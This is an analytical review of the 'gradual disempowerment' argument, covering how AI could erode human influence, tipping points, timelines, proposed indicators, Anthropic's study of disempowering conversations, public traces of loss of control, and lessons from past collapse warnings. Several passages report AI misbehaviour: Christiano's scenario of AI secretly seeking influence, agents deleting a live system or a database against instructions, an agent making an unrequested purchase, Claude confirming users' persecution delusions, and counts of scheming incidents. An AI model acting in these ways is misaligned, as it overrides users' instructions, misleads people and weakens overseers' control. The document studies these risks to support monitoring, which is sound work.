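People influence institutions partly through explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need them. The East German government fell when people stopped obeying it, and Silicon Valley Bank fell when depositors withdrew their money. An institution that didn't need their obedience or money could have ignored them. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' need for people is the main reason that economies, states and cultures have served human interests as well as they have.

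AI could reduce the need in each system:

| System | What it needs from people | What could replace this | What people would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work and business decisions | AI workers and managers | Wages and the power to strike |
| Culture | Creative work, attention and company | AI-made stories and AI companions | Much of their say over which ideas spread |
| State | Taxes, officials and soldiers | Taxes on AI profits, automated offices and security forces | The power to withhold money or service |

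Competition then rewards replacing people with AI. A company that keeps human staff for work that AI does better and more cheaply loses customers to one that doesn't. A government may worry that a rival state will automate first and make decisions faster. Each decision can be sensible by itself, and nobody has to want the overall result. Kulveit and colleagues expect that those who resist the pressure will eventually lose out to those who give in.

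Institutions already pursue some goals that people don't want, such as selling products that are profitable because they are addictive. They currently depend on human employees, who may object or leak documents. AI could help institutions pursue these goals more aggressively.

When people lose influence in one system, they become less able to defend their influence in the others. Voters could use the influence they have left to demand laws that protect jobs, for example. But companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profits on lobbying and on changing public opinion, and a government that taxes those profits has less reason to listen to the workers. If AI also gives governments more power over what people believe, people will find it harder to organize.

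Companies will probably replace workers when this saves money. It is much less certain that voting would stop working once governments no longer depended on voters' taxes, because people also obey constitutions out of habit and conviction. The argument for gradual disempowerment is strongest if legal rights depend, in the long run, on the bargaining power of the people who hold them.

### Richer but less influential

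Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, though they may live better than before. In absolute disempowerment, they become less able to meet their needs and direct their own lives.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year. People decide how to use 90 of them, and AI systems decide how to use the other 10 with little human direction. Years later the economy produces 1,000 units, and people decide how to use 200. They are more than twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 90% to 20%. AI-run organizations can now outspend them four to one on land and electricity. If this competition raised people's cost of living to two and a half times its old level, they would be poorer than at the start, and their disempowerment would be absolute as well as relative.

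The relative stage could be pleasant. Someone who types one sentence and gets a finished film has gained an ability, even though the AI system made nearly all the decisions in it. People's living standards and sense of their own power could both rise while their share of the decisions fell.

States that live on oil income offer a partial precedent. A government that gets its money from oil doesn't need to tax a productive population, so it has less reason to let people choose their leaders. It can also afford to keep them content, as most of the major Arab oil exporters did in 2011. If AI income worked the same way, people's loss of influence would probably look like stability, and a forecasting model based on signs of unrest would not detect it.

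The comparison with oil states could overstate or understate the risk from AI. Norway was a firmly established democracy before it found oil and remained one, so existing institutions can survive oil wealth. Political scientists also still dispute how much oil contributes to autocracy, if it does at all. But oil-funded rulers need human soldiers, who can desert, as part of Libya's army did under Muammar al-Qaddafi. A ruler with automated security forces would not have that weakness.

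### Two related accounts

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a similar decline in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). He worried that AI would get very good at improving what is easy to measure, such as profits or the number of reported crimes, while what people really want, such as safety, is harder to measure and gets left behind. People would gradually lose the ability to correct this. Christiano also described a more violent version that depends on some AI systems secretly seeking influence, which Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not require. These systems behave well until society relies on them so heavily that it could not recover if many of them failed at once, and then a war or other crisis sets off the failure.

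The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" AI catastrophes with "accumulative" ones. In her accumulative scenario, as Jedlička recounts in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the harms include manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations. Society could survive each alone, but together they wear down its resilience until it collapses irreversibly. Her scenario ends in a breakdown, whereas the institutions that Kulveit and colleagues describe could keep working efficiently without serving people.

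### What would a tipping point be?

Kulveit and colleagues list identifying critical thresholds as an open research problem. It is hard partly because "tipping point" could mean a runaway feedback loop, the loss of the ability to reverse course, or a sudden breakdown after slow erosion. Each would need a different kind of warning.

Feedback between systems can level off or run away, depending on its strength. Suppose that whenever people lose 10 points of influence in one system, the effects on the other systems make them lose another 5. Those 5 lead to a loss of 2.5 more, and so on, until the total loss levels off at 20. If every 10 points lost instead lead to a loss of another 12, each round of losses is larger than the one before, and the decline speeds up until something else stops it. The tipping point is where each loss leads to a further loss of the same size. Kulveit and colleagues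 give good reasons to expect feedback between the systems, but nobody has measured whether it is strong enough to pass that point. Of the three possibilities, this one is closest to the tipping points in which critical slowing down can appear, but nobody has a suitable time series of influence to analyse.

People could lose the means to reverse course even if disempowerment never accelerates. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as the lasting loss of both meaningful influence over civilization's long-term direction and any realistic way to restore that influence. They stress that people who delegate decisions to AI systems have not been permanently disempowered if they can still overrule the systems, replace them or change the institutions around them.

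By this definition, the point of no return would probably come well before people had lost all their influence. Imagine a country whose AI systems run its payments. Parliament has the legal right to switch them off, but the staff who knew how to run payments without them have retired. If training replacements takes five years and the economy could survive only a month without payments, parliament can't use that right. There need not have been any visible event on the day this became true. The Afghan air force was in a similar position in 2021, after the foreign contractors who repaired its helicopters had left.

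Loss of control to AI is a matter of degree, because a country could usually reverse it by accepting enough expense and disruption. The loss may stay hidden until somebody tries to reverse it, since an official chart of who can overrule whom doesn't show whether anyone still has the skill to do so. A government could find out by running an office without AI for a week, just as hospitals test their backup generators.

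A sudden breakdown after slow erosion would most resemble the collapses of states and banks. Dependence on AI would be the structural vulnerability, and a cyberattack or a failure shared by many AI systems could be the trigger. But a breakdown might also benefit people. Jedlička thinks events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time, until unrest or revolution broke out without apparent warning. If people were hiding their anger, as in Kuran's theory, nobody could have predicted when this would happen.

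Of the three, the loss of the means to reverse course is the best supported, because it requires only that skills and alternatives disappear when people stop using them, which happens often. Runaway feedback depends on a quantity that nobody has measured, and nobody can predict when a breakdown would be triggered.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička's main objection is that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues contain only feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out resistance and treat people as onlookers. New technology has often provoked organized opposition, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12 to the creative-industry unions that have gone on strike over AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organize better than the machine-breakers did. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the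 European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so a uniform worldwide decline seems unlikely to him.

He adds that a forecast of AI's arrival can change what happens, because people may react so strongly to the expected technology that they redirect its development before it arrives. He calls this a "social singularity." People could likewise prevent gradual disempowerment if enough of them believed the theory and acted on it. The theory has already reached a general audience through reports such as CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, published in October 2026.

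This is a strong objection to how smoothly the scenarios unfold. In the example, resistance could reduce the further loss from 12 points to 5. But the objection doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and mass protests often succeed because soldiers refuse to shoot. AI could weaken both sources of power, so opposition would be most effective early, when people have lost little and have the least reason to revolt. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-assisted security forces to contain a late revolt.

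Differences between countries help only if competition between them is weak. If Europe kept people in charge of more decisions and became much poorer or militarily weaker, its voters might give up the arrangement. If the losses were small, Europe could be both a refuge and an example. Neither side estimates how large they would be.

### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but they think the speed depends more on how fast people and organizations change than on how fast AI improves. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They see existing institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and want society to become more resilient instead of relying mainly on making AI models safe.

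If they are right, people have more time. But Kulveit and colleagues never assumed that change would be fast, and a slow loss of influence may be harder to notice than a quick one. The more important disagreement is about whether the bottlenecks will last. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether drug testing can become faster, perhaps by doing more of it on computers. That could save many lives. But clinical trials also let doctors, patients and regulators say no, and a reform that removes the delay may also remove that veto. Whether people keep their influence will depend on the details of such reforms.

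Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi's essay *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) disputes that even artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human abilities across the board, would make a "truly post-human bureaucracy" possible. If they are right, governments would always need some human officials. That would matter a great deal for whether humans stay in control, but less for whether most people keep their influence, because a state run by a few thousand officials with AI systems would still have little need of its other citizens.

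### How much influence do people have now?

Another doubt is about Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that today's institutions serve people fairly well, though not perfectly or justly. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002. They found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organized interest groups, the citizens generally lost. Even large majorities often failed to get the policy changes they wanted.

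Gilens and Page studied whether policy follows opinion, which is explicit influence. They didn't measure how much a government does for people because it needs healthy workers, taxpayers and recruits, so their finding doesn't show that ordinary people have little influence left for AI to take. If votes already count for less than people think, people depend even more on being useful, and AI threatens that usefulness. The finding also gives less reason to hope that voters would stop the process once they noticed it.

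### How long is "gradual"?

The word "gradual" describes how people would lose influence and implies no minimum duration. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

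Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI has sped up that progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even with their most aggressive model, they had forecast less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

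The forecasts have been unstable. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, then gave even odds that AI would replace the best AI researchers before 2029. All the revisions were towards earlier dates, but given how surprised the group was in November, future revisions could go in either direction.

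In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts most of METR's findings but thinks people are drawing too much from them. METR measured the speed of AI research, not whether an AI system that excels at it would soon excel at everything else. Excelling in other fields may require data that takes time to collect. He also suspects that part of the acceleration comes from companies using more computing power for experiments. Kapoor and colleagues doubt even AI's ability to do AI research. They had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

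Recent experience favours the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions about the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, the general public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and their forecasts were just slightly too high. But this was a single period, and the forecasts were about what AI can do, not how quickly a tax office or an army will reorganize around it.

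The time available therefore depends on how long the technology takes to arrive and how long institutions then take to adopt it. Suppose AI that outperforms experts arrives at the end of 2027. If institutions take ten years to hand over most of their work, people have until the late 2030s to pass laws and keep alternatives running. If competition cuts this to three years, the handover is finished by the end of 2030, before the US president elected in 2028 is halfway through the term. In that case, a country that needs five years to rebuild its human staff would have to start before the technology arrives.

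*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now fears a faster takeover by AI systems, which he thinks could happen within 6 to 12 months at the current pace, and that he has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. A takeover that soon would come before most institutions had handed over their work to AI. But the more work they had already handed over, the less the AI systems would need to seize.

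## Proposed and measured signs that people are losing influence to AI

A government would find very few figures that show whether its citizens are losing influence to AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics, but they give a value for only one, labour's share of income. The table lists their main proposals and who could supply the data.

| Sign | What to count | Who has the data | Regular public series? |
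|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Pay as a share of national income | Statistics offices | Yes, about 60% in the US |
| AI's share of output | Value of what AI produces | Companies | No |
| Unsupervised AI spending | Money AI systems spend without a person's approval | Banks, payment firms, companies | No |
| AI's share of popular content | Time people spend on works made mainly by AI | Streaming and social media platforms | Only from single platforms |
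| Reliance on AI companions | Number and depth of relationships with AI | AI companies, survey researchers | Scattered studies |
| AI in lawmaking | Share of legal text that AI drafts | Parliaments, ministries | No |
| AI in security forces | Decisions that AI makes or proposes | Armies, police | No, and much of it is secret |
| Complexity of legislation | Length, cross-references, difficulty of the text | Anyone, since laws are public | No agreed index |

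### Economic signs

American workers' share of income has stayed near 60% for over a century by the measure Kulveit and colleagues use. Other measures have changed, including the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure for non-farm businesses, which was above 60% for most of the second half of the twentieth century and had fallen to about 54% by late 2025. Most of that fall came before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so AI can't be the main cause. Economists have blamed offshoring, weaker unions and the market power of large companies, and any of these could hide or mimic an effect of AI.

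The labour share could also stay the same while people lose influence. For example, an insurer might keep all its staff on the same wages but have them approve whatever an AI system recommends.

AI's share of output would be a more direct measure, and Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to count it separately from labour and capital. But it is hard to decide how much AI produced. Suppose a law firm charges $1,000 for a contract that an AI system drafted in one minute and a lawyer checked in ten. National accounts record the firm's wages and profits and attribute nothing to AI. Statisticians would credit AI with an eleventh of the value if they divided it by working time, but with nearly all of it if they divided it by the number of words written.

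Measures of unsupervised spending have a similar problem. If a manager gives an AI system $10,000 a month for advertising and it buys 4,000 adverts, the manager has approved either all of the spending or none of it, depending on whether approving the budget counts as approving each purchase.

### Cultural and political signs

If creators labelled their work honestly, platforms could measure AI's share of popular content fairly easily. They would need to count listening or viewing time, because a music service can hold many AI-made songs that hardly anyone plays. Many works will combine human and AI contributions, such as a novel that a person planned and an AI system wrote.

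Reliable data on lawmaking are even scarcer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of the British parliamentary record that found sudden increases in wording typical of ChatGPT, which suggests that members of parliament use it to write speeches. However, this is evidence about speeches rather than laws, and nobody knows how many of those members had decided what they wanted to say before using ChatGPT.

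Kulveit and colleagues suggest using the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand the law. Anyone could measure this today and extend the series back for decades. But human legislators were making tax codes longer and more complicated well before AI. A parliament that let AI write its laws in short, plain sentences would also appear to do well on this measure while losing influence.

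Kulveit and colleagues also want indicators of how a loss of human influence in one system affects other systems, such as how much lobbying AI does. No one tracks these indicators over time either, so the best measurements so far are of individuals, from an AI company's own records.

### What 1.5 million conversations show

Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for "situational disempowerment", which people suffer to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't match their values. Most of the team work at Anthropic or helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

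One of their examples is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could mislead this person into thinking the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure them into a view of nature that isn't their own, or write their public comment and get their position wrong.

A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. A small AI model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, an assistant that confirms a user's delusion about a government plot creates severe potential for distorted beliefs. In moderate and severe cases, the model also checked for signs that the harm had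 happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written.

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential, share of conversations | Moderate or severe conversations examined | Signs that it happened, share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 7,200 | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 7,883 | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 13,172 | 0.018% |

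If the third column includes every moderate or severe conversation in the sample, the rates are about 0.5% for beliefs, 0.5% for value judgements and 0.9% for actions. In the worst cases, Claude told users that their theories of persecution were "CONFIRMED", or wrote the full text of romantic messages for them over dozens of exchanges. Some users who sent such messages later wrote that "it wasn't me".

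The risk depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% of those on health and below 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

The study also provides some of the missing data on AI companions. The researchers examined 4,150 conversations with signs of moderate or severe emotional attachment, which would be about 0.3% of the sample. These users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist, and many treated it as a romantic partner. About a quarter of those who relied on it heavily had no working support from other people.

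Sharma and colleagues calculate that even at these low rates, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

The small rates are also hard to measure accurately. The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but a rater who always answered "mild" would also be within one level of every rating except "severe". If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the severe cases of distorted beliefs. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

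### Is it getting worse?

The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic keeps these longer than other conversations. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It rose even within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal subjects can't fully explain the increase. Signs of actual harm rose in the summer and then fell.

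People who rate conversations differ from typical users, and their reasons for rating can change. Suppose that users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 50 are disempowering and 500 are complaints about technical failures. If a better model eliminates 400 of the complaints, disempowering conversations rise from 5% to 8.3% of the total, although there are still 50 of them. Sharma and colleagues mention this possibility, as well as the possibility that users became more willing to discuss their troubles. The increase began around the release of two new Claude models but was too gradual for the release alone to explain.

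Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and to those in which they had apparently adopted false beliefs. They were less satisfied than average only when they showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. Satisfaction ratings would therefore be a poor warning system, and training an AI on them could make the problem worse.

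Even a perfect version of this study would miss most of what Kulveit and colleagues describe. It treats each conversation separately, so it can't follow a person over time, and it covers only one company's consumers, so it can't show how armies, courts and employers use AI. For example, a clerk could lose a job to AI without ever having talked to it. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without individual disempowerment.

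Their definition also leaves out most loss of skill, such as when someone forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. That is reasonable for an individual, but a country whose officials had all forgotten how to do their jobs without AI would find it very hard to change course. The researchers published their instructions to the rating model, so other AI companies could repeat the study. Repeating it every year on random samples would show the trend much more clearly.

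### Traces in contracts, budgets and filings

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked whether investigators without access to an AI company's private conversations could detect a loss of control from public records. They interviewed 14 practitioners from fields including AI security, cybersecurity and human rights investigation, then rated 12 observable traces by how feasible each is to detect and how much it would reveal. The table lists five of these traces.

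| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations, shared by users, in which AI disobeys or manipulates | High | High |
| AI does far more than its task requires | High | High |
| Procurement, budgets and regulatory filings suggest that an institution is drifting | High | Medium |
| Reports in public databases of AI incidents | High | Medium |
| AI makes unexpected connections to outside systems | Low, or high with a regulator's access | High |

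The traces in procurement, budgets and filings are the most relevant to gradual disempowerment. Bollinger and colleagues imagine a defence ministry that lets an AI system manage its supplies. The system pursues efficiency, makes more and more purchasing decisions on its own, and gives explanations that satisfy its overseers. After six months, the ministry can't easily overrule it without disrupting operations.

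Outsiders might notice that a ministry is buying from fewer suppliers, that its spending no longer matches its stated strategy, or that a series of contract changes has widened its AI system's role. Company statements may also change from "AI-assisted" to "AI-driven", and job advertisements may show that a company is cutting its safety staff. Many governments publish procurement data or release them on request. These records often go back decades, so investigators can establish what was normal before an agency adopted AI, which they can do for hardly any other proposed sign.

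But ministries also buy from fewer suppliers when companies merge, and contracts were growing long before AI. Comparing agencies that adopted AI with similar ones that didn't, over the same years, could help separate the causes. If supplier numbers fell equally in both groups, AI would probably not be the reason. Even a clear difference would not show whether officials had chosen the change or failed to notice it, so "medium" seems a fair rating.

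Another finding from the interviews is that as AI agents prove useful, their supervisors check the results less carefully, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. One software engineer expected cases in which AI systems "just did things" and people let them do so out of laziness. Bollinger and colleagues connect this with an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. By their account, a coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug deleted and rebuilt a live system, interrupting service for 13 hours.

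They also cite reports that officers in an armed conflict approved AI-proposed targets in as little as 20 seconds, which they spent mainly confirming one demographic characteristic. An organization could easily record how long its staff spend on each approval, but the finding rests on practitioners' experience and a few incidents. The study did not measure how the quality of checking changed as people came to trust an agent.

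The 12 traces are also unvalidated, because when the study appeared in June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed loss of control to test them on. They cite a British project that found 698 credible incidents of AI scheming in 183,000 publicly shared conversations, with almost five times as many in the last month as in the first. Public sources can therefore reveal misbehaviour, but the increase may be partly due to more people using AI agents and posting about them.

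### Degrees of lost control

Calling every incident of AI misbehaviour a "loss of control" could make people stop listening. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organization Apollo Research, worry that a vague definition will encourage "crying wolf" and make the real danger seem speculative. In their playbook for governments, they therefore distinguish three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is easy to contain. One AI system deleted a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing. Another bought a product when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
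- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult and perhaps very expensive to contain, but people can still contain it.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would.

Stix and colleagues place the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. They adjusted for inflation a threshold from a 2011 US government assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the damage. Eight of these were bounded and four ended in extinction.

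The scale lets officials record small failures without declaring an emergency each time. Stix and colleagues still want them to pay attention to deviations, since some may be "canaries in the coal mine" for something worse. But the scale would probably miss gradual disempowerment, which they leave out of their study because it is so uncertain. They define the degrees by severity and persistence, yet use the same estimate of economic damage for both. A change that does little economic harm but is nearly impossible to reverse, such as people losing influence while growing richer, therefore has no place on their chart.

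Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because it may be hard to say when control was lost, and because the damage may come much later.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report offers a more suitable measure. It defines loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) cites this definition and counts gradual disempowerment as an "accidental" form of loss of control. Under the report's definition, a government should ask how hard it would be to take back control, whether or not AI has done any damage yet.

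In their playbook, Stix and colleagues warn of a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a disaster once something goes wrong. This resembles the structural vulnerability of a bank before a run. They advise giving each system only the permissions its task requires. To track this vulnerability, a government could keep a list of the AI systems that can move money, change official records or operate infrastructure without a person's approval, and publish the total every year.

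### One indicator with two meanings

Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces them. A simple indicator shows why this is difficult. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 benefit claims a month. An AI system drafts every decision, and an official can change the draft before the agency issues it. The indicator is the share of decisions issued with no human changes except corrections to spelling and layout.

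Let *e* be the share of drafts that are wrong and *c* the share of wrong drafts that officials correct. If officials never change a correct draft, the indicator equals 1 − *ec*. It can rise because the AI system makes fewer mistakes or because officials correct a smaller share of them.

| | At the start | Later, with better advice | Later, with weaker checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 2,000 | 400 | 2,000 |
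| Share of wrong drafts corrected | 90% | 90% | 18% |
| Decisions changed | 1,800 | 360 | 360 |
| Issued without human change | 82% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Wrong decisions issued | 200 | 40 | 1,640 |

The indicator rises from 82% to 96.4% in both cases, but the number of claimants who get a wrong decision falls by four-fifths with better advice and grows eightfold with weaker checking.

The agency can test whether officials still check drafts properly by planting errors. Over a few months, it could insert mistakes into 200 drafts without telling officials which ones, and intercept any mistakes the officials miss before they reach a claimant. Officials who still check properly would catch about 180, compared with about 36 for those who have stopped. The margin of error would be only about five percentage points. Airports test their security staff in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to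 X-ray scans.

The planted errors have to resemble the AI system's real ones. An inattentive official may notice a wrong name but miss that the system consistently underrates chronic pain. The agency should therefore also have experienced people decide a random sample of claims without seeing the drafts. Comparing their decisions with the drafts gives an estimate of *e*. The estimate is less reliable if they learned the job from the AI system, because they may share its mistakes.

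Better advice can also lead to weaker checking. If 20% of drafts are wrong, an official who handles 20 claims a day sees four wrong drafts daily. If 0.1% are wrong, the official sees one about every ten weeks and gets little practice at spotting them.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models mathematically how such reliance might grow. The share of a person's behaviour that follows an AI adviser, *ε*, changes each period according to *ε*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *δ*)*ε*ₜ + *η*(1 − *ε*ₜ), where *η* is how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance and *δ* is how quickly reliance fades. If *ε* starts at 20%, with *η* = 0.05 and *δ* = 0.01 a month, it reaches 53% after one year and 77% after three. Reliance can grow in this model even if the advice is bad. Oberman calls the model a deliberate caricature, and the values here are only illustrative.

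Oberman measures people's power by what they can still achieve whatever the adviser tells them. The planted errors test this for individual claims, because they show what officials do when the advice is bad. They don't test whether elected politicians can still change the agency's policy. That would require checking what happens after parliament changes the rules, for example by extending a benefit to part-time carers. If those carers are still refused a year later because only the AI system's supplier knows how to alter it, parliament has lost influence over the agency, even if officials catch every planted error.

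## What separated caught from missed cases, and what carries over to AI

Nobody can yet score the proposed signs of lost influence, because no society is known to have lost its influence to AI. The best alternative is to study warnings of other collapses and see what the good ones had in common. The table counts a collapse as caught if even one forecaster was right beforehand, which is a generous standard.

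| Collapse | Vulnerability seen? | Period right? | Trigger seen? | Did anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1979 | Not by the CIA | No | No | No |
| East Germany, 1989 | Only by officials with secret polls | No | No | No |
| Yugoslavia, 1991 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Hardly |
| Soviet Union, 1991 | Yes, from 1977 | Loosely, from June 1991 | Yes, the coup | Hardly |
| Tunisia and Egypt, 2011 | Partly | No | Only in Egypt, by investors | No |
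| Afghanistan, 2021 | Yes | By the CIA in May | Yes, the US withdrawal | Partly, and late |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Partly | No | No | Too slowly |
| Syria, 2024 | Hardly | No | No | No |
| Typical US bank failure since 1959 | Yes | Roughly, within one to three years | Seldom mattered | Often late |

Somebody usually saw at least part of the vulnerability. Far fewer forecasters correctly predicted roughly when the collapse would happen, and correct warnings rarely led to timely action. The next table lists institutions that survived despite a forecast of their collapse or an apparent warning sign.

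| Institution | Forecast or signal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Najibullah's Afghan government | In 1988 US agencies expected it to fall once Soviet troops had left | It lasted three more years |
| Morgan Stanley, 2008 | The cost of insuring its debt soared | It survived with government support |
| Morocco's monarchy, 2011 | The cost of insuring the country's debt rose by over 60% in weeks | The king kept his throne |
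| Ethiopia's government, 2021 | US officials urged Americans to leave as rebels threatened the capital | The capital did not fall |
| Ukraine's government, 2022 | Congress heard that Kyiv would fall within days | The army held the city |

Five differences might explain why some warnings were better than others. There are too few cases to prove any of them, especially since most were included because they are famous. Even if each difference is treated as a simple yes or no, there are 32 possible combinations, far more than there are cases.

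### Regular figures on the slow change

Failing banks usually lose money for years, and their quarterly accounts show the losses. The CIA's estimates of Soviet growth were too high but still showed the slowdown. By contrast, no one regularly measured whether Egyptian soldiers would fire on a crowd, and the US military's ratings of Afghan units left out morale.

Regularly reported figures helped only when they measured something close to the cause of the collapse. A bank's losses, for example, directly reduce its capital. Tunisia's steady economic growth had little bearing on how its army would act, so good statistics made the country look safer than it was. Silicon Valley Bank disclosed both its unrealized losses and its uninsured deposits, but investors do not seem to have priced in the danger of the combination.

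For gradual disempowerment, this condition mostly isn't met. Labour's share of income is the only proposed indicator with a long public series, and people could lose influence without any change in it. Governments could start better series cheaply, but they can't go back and collect the missing years. For example, if an agency doesn't test its officials in 2026 to see how many planted errors they catch, it will have no 2026 figure to compare with its results in 2031.

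### Many past cases

Forecasts were best where there were the most cases to learn from. The model built on thousands of American bank failures rates a bank that will fail within a year as riskier than a survivor about 95% of the time. National banking crises are much rarer, and the equivalent figure for models of them is 65 to 75%. But banks resemble one another more than countries do and publish better data, so the number of cases may not be the main reason for the difference.

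Some good forecasts had very few precedents. Over 25 years, specialists on nuclear weapons made good forecasts although only a handful of countries had ever built a bomb. In April 1991, CIA analysts outlined the coming Soviet coup from speeches, orders and troop movements. Both groups could follow visible steps that had to come before the event. But thousands of past failures would probably not have helped the bank model predict the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in an unusual way.

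There is no past case of a society losing its influence to AI. Researchers could instead study smaller units, such as tax offices and insurers that hand most of their decisions to AI, and count how many can still change course a few years later. Even if all 60 organizations in such a study could, the true rate of failure might be as high as 5%, because a 5% rate would produce no failures among 60 about one time in 20. A study of individual organizations would also miss any feedback between the economy, culture and the state.

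### Data that doesn't come from the institution

Relying on an institution's own figures did damage at Silicon Valley Bank and in Afghanistan. The bank made its risk measurements look better, and the US military graded the Afghan units it was training.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how independent data helped inspectors enforce an arms control treaty that banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the missiles apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Both governments could trust the result because trained experts could check it against an objective standard.

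Independence is not enough, however. Federal Reserve supervisors could examine whatever they liked at Silicon Valley Bank and had recorded many of its problems before it failed. In *Warning Intelligence*, the veteran warning analyst Grabo considers the crucial part of warning to be how people interpret the evidence and what they then do with it.

AI companies hold most of the data on how people use AI, and the best study of disempowerment in conversations came largely from Anthropic staff. Fujimoto and Benz write that no measurement comparable to the neutron test can detect harmful behaviour by an AI system before it happens. Experts do not yet generally accept methods for reading a neural network's inner workings as conclusive.

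That obstacle is less serious for gradual disempowerment than for a sudden takeover. An auditor who switches off a ministry's AI system for a week and counts the finished cases doesn't need to understand the system's internal reasoning. Governments therefore already have access to much of the evidence about themselves, but to little such evidence about private employers or people's conversations.

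### Doubts that can surface

Collapses surprise people most when those who know about the weakness keep quiet. East German leaders kept opinion polls secret, and hardly anyone could tell how many Syrian soldiers were unwilling to fight. Where insiders could object, some of their objections were excellent. The CIA's deputy director for intelligence recorded his dissent in a 1989 intelligence estimate on the Soviet Union, and 23 US embassy staff in Kabul warned of a collapse in July 2021.

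Neither warning changed policy much. We also remember dissenters more easily when they were right. Large organizations probably always contain some people who expect disaster, so a single dissent is weak evidence unless we know how often such dissents are correct.

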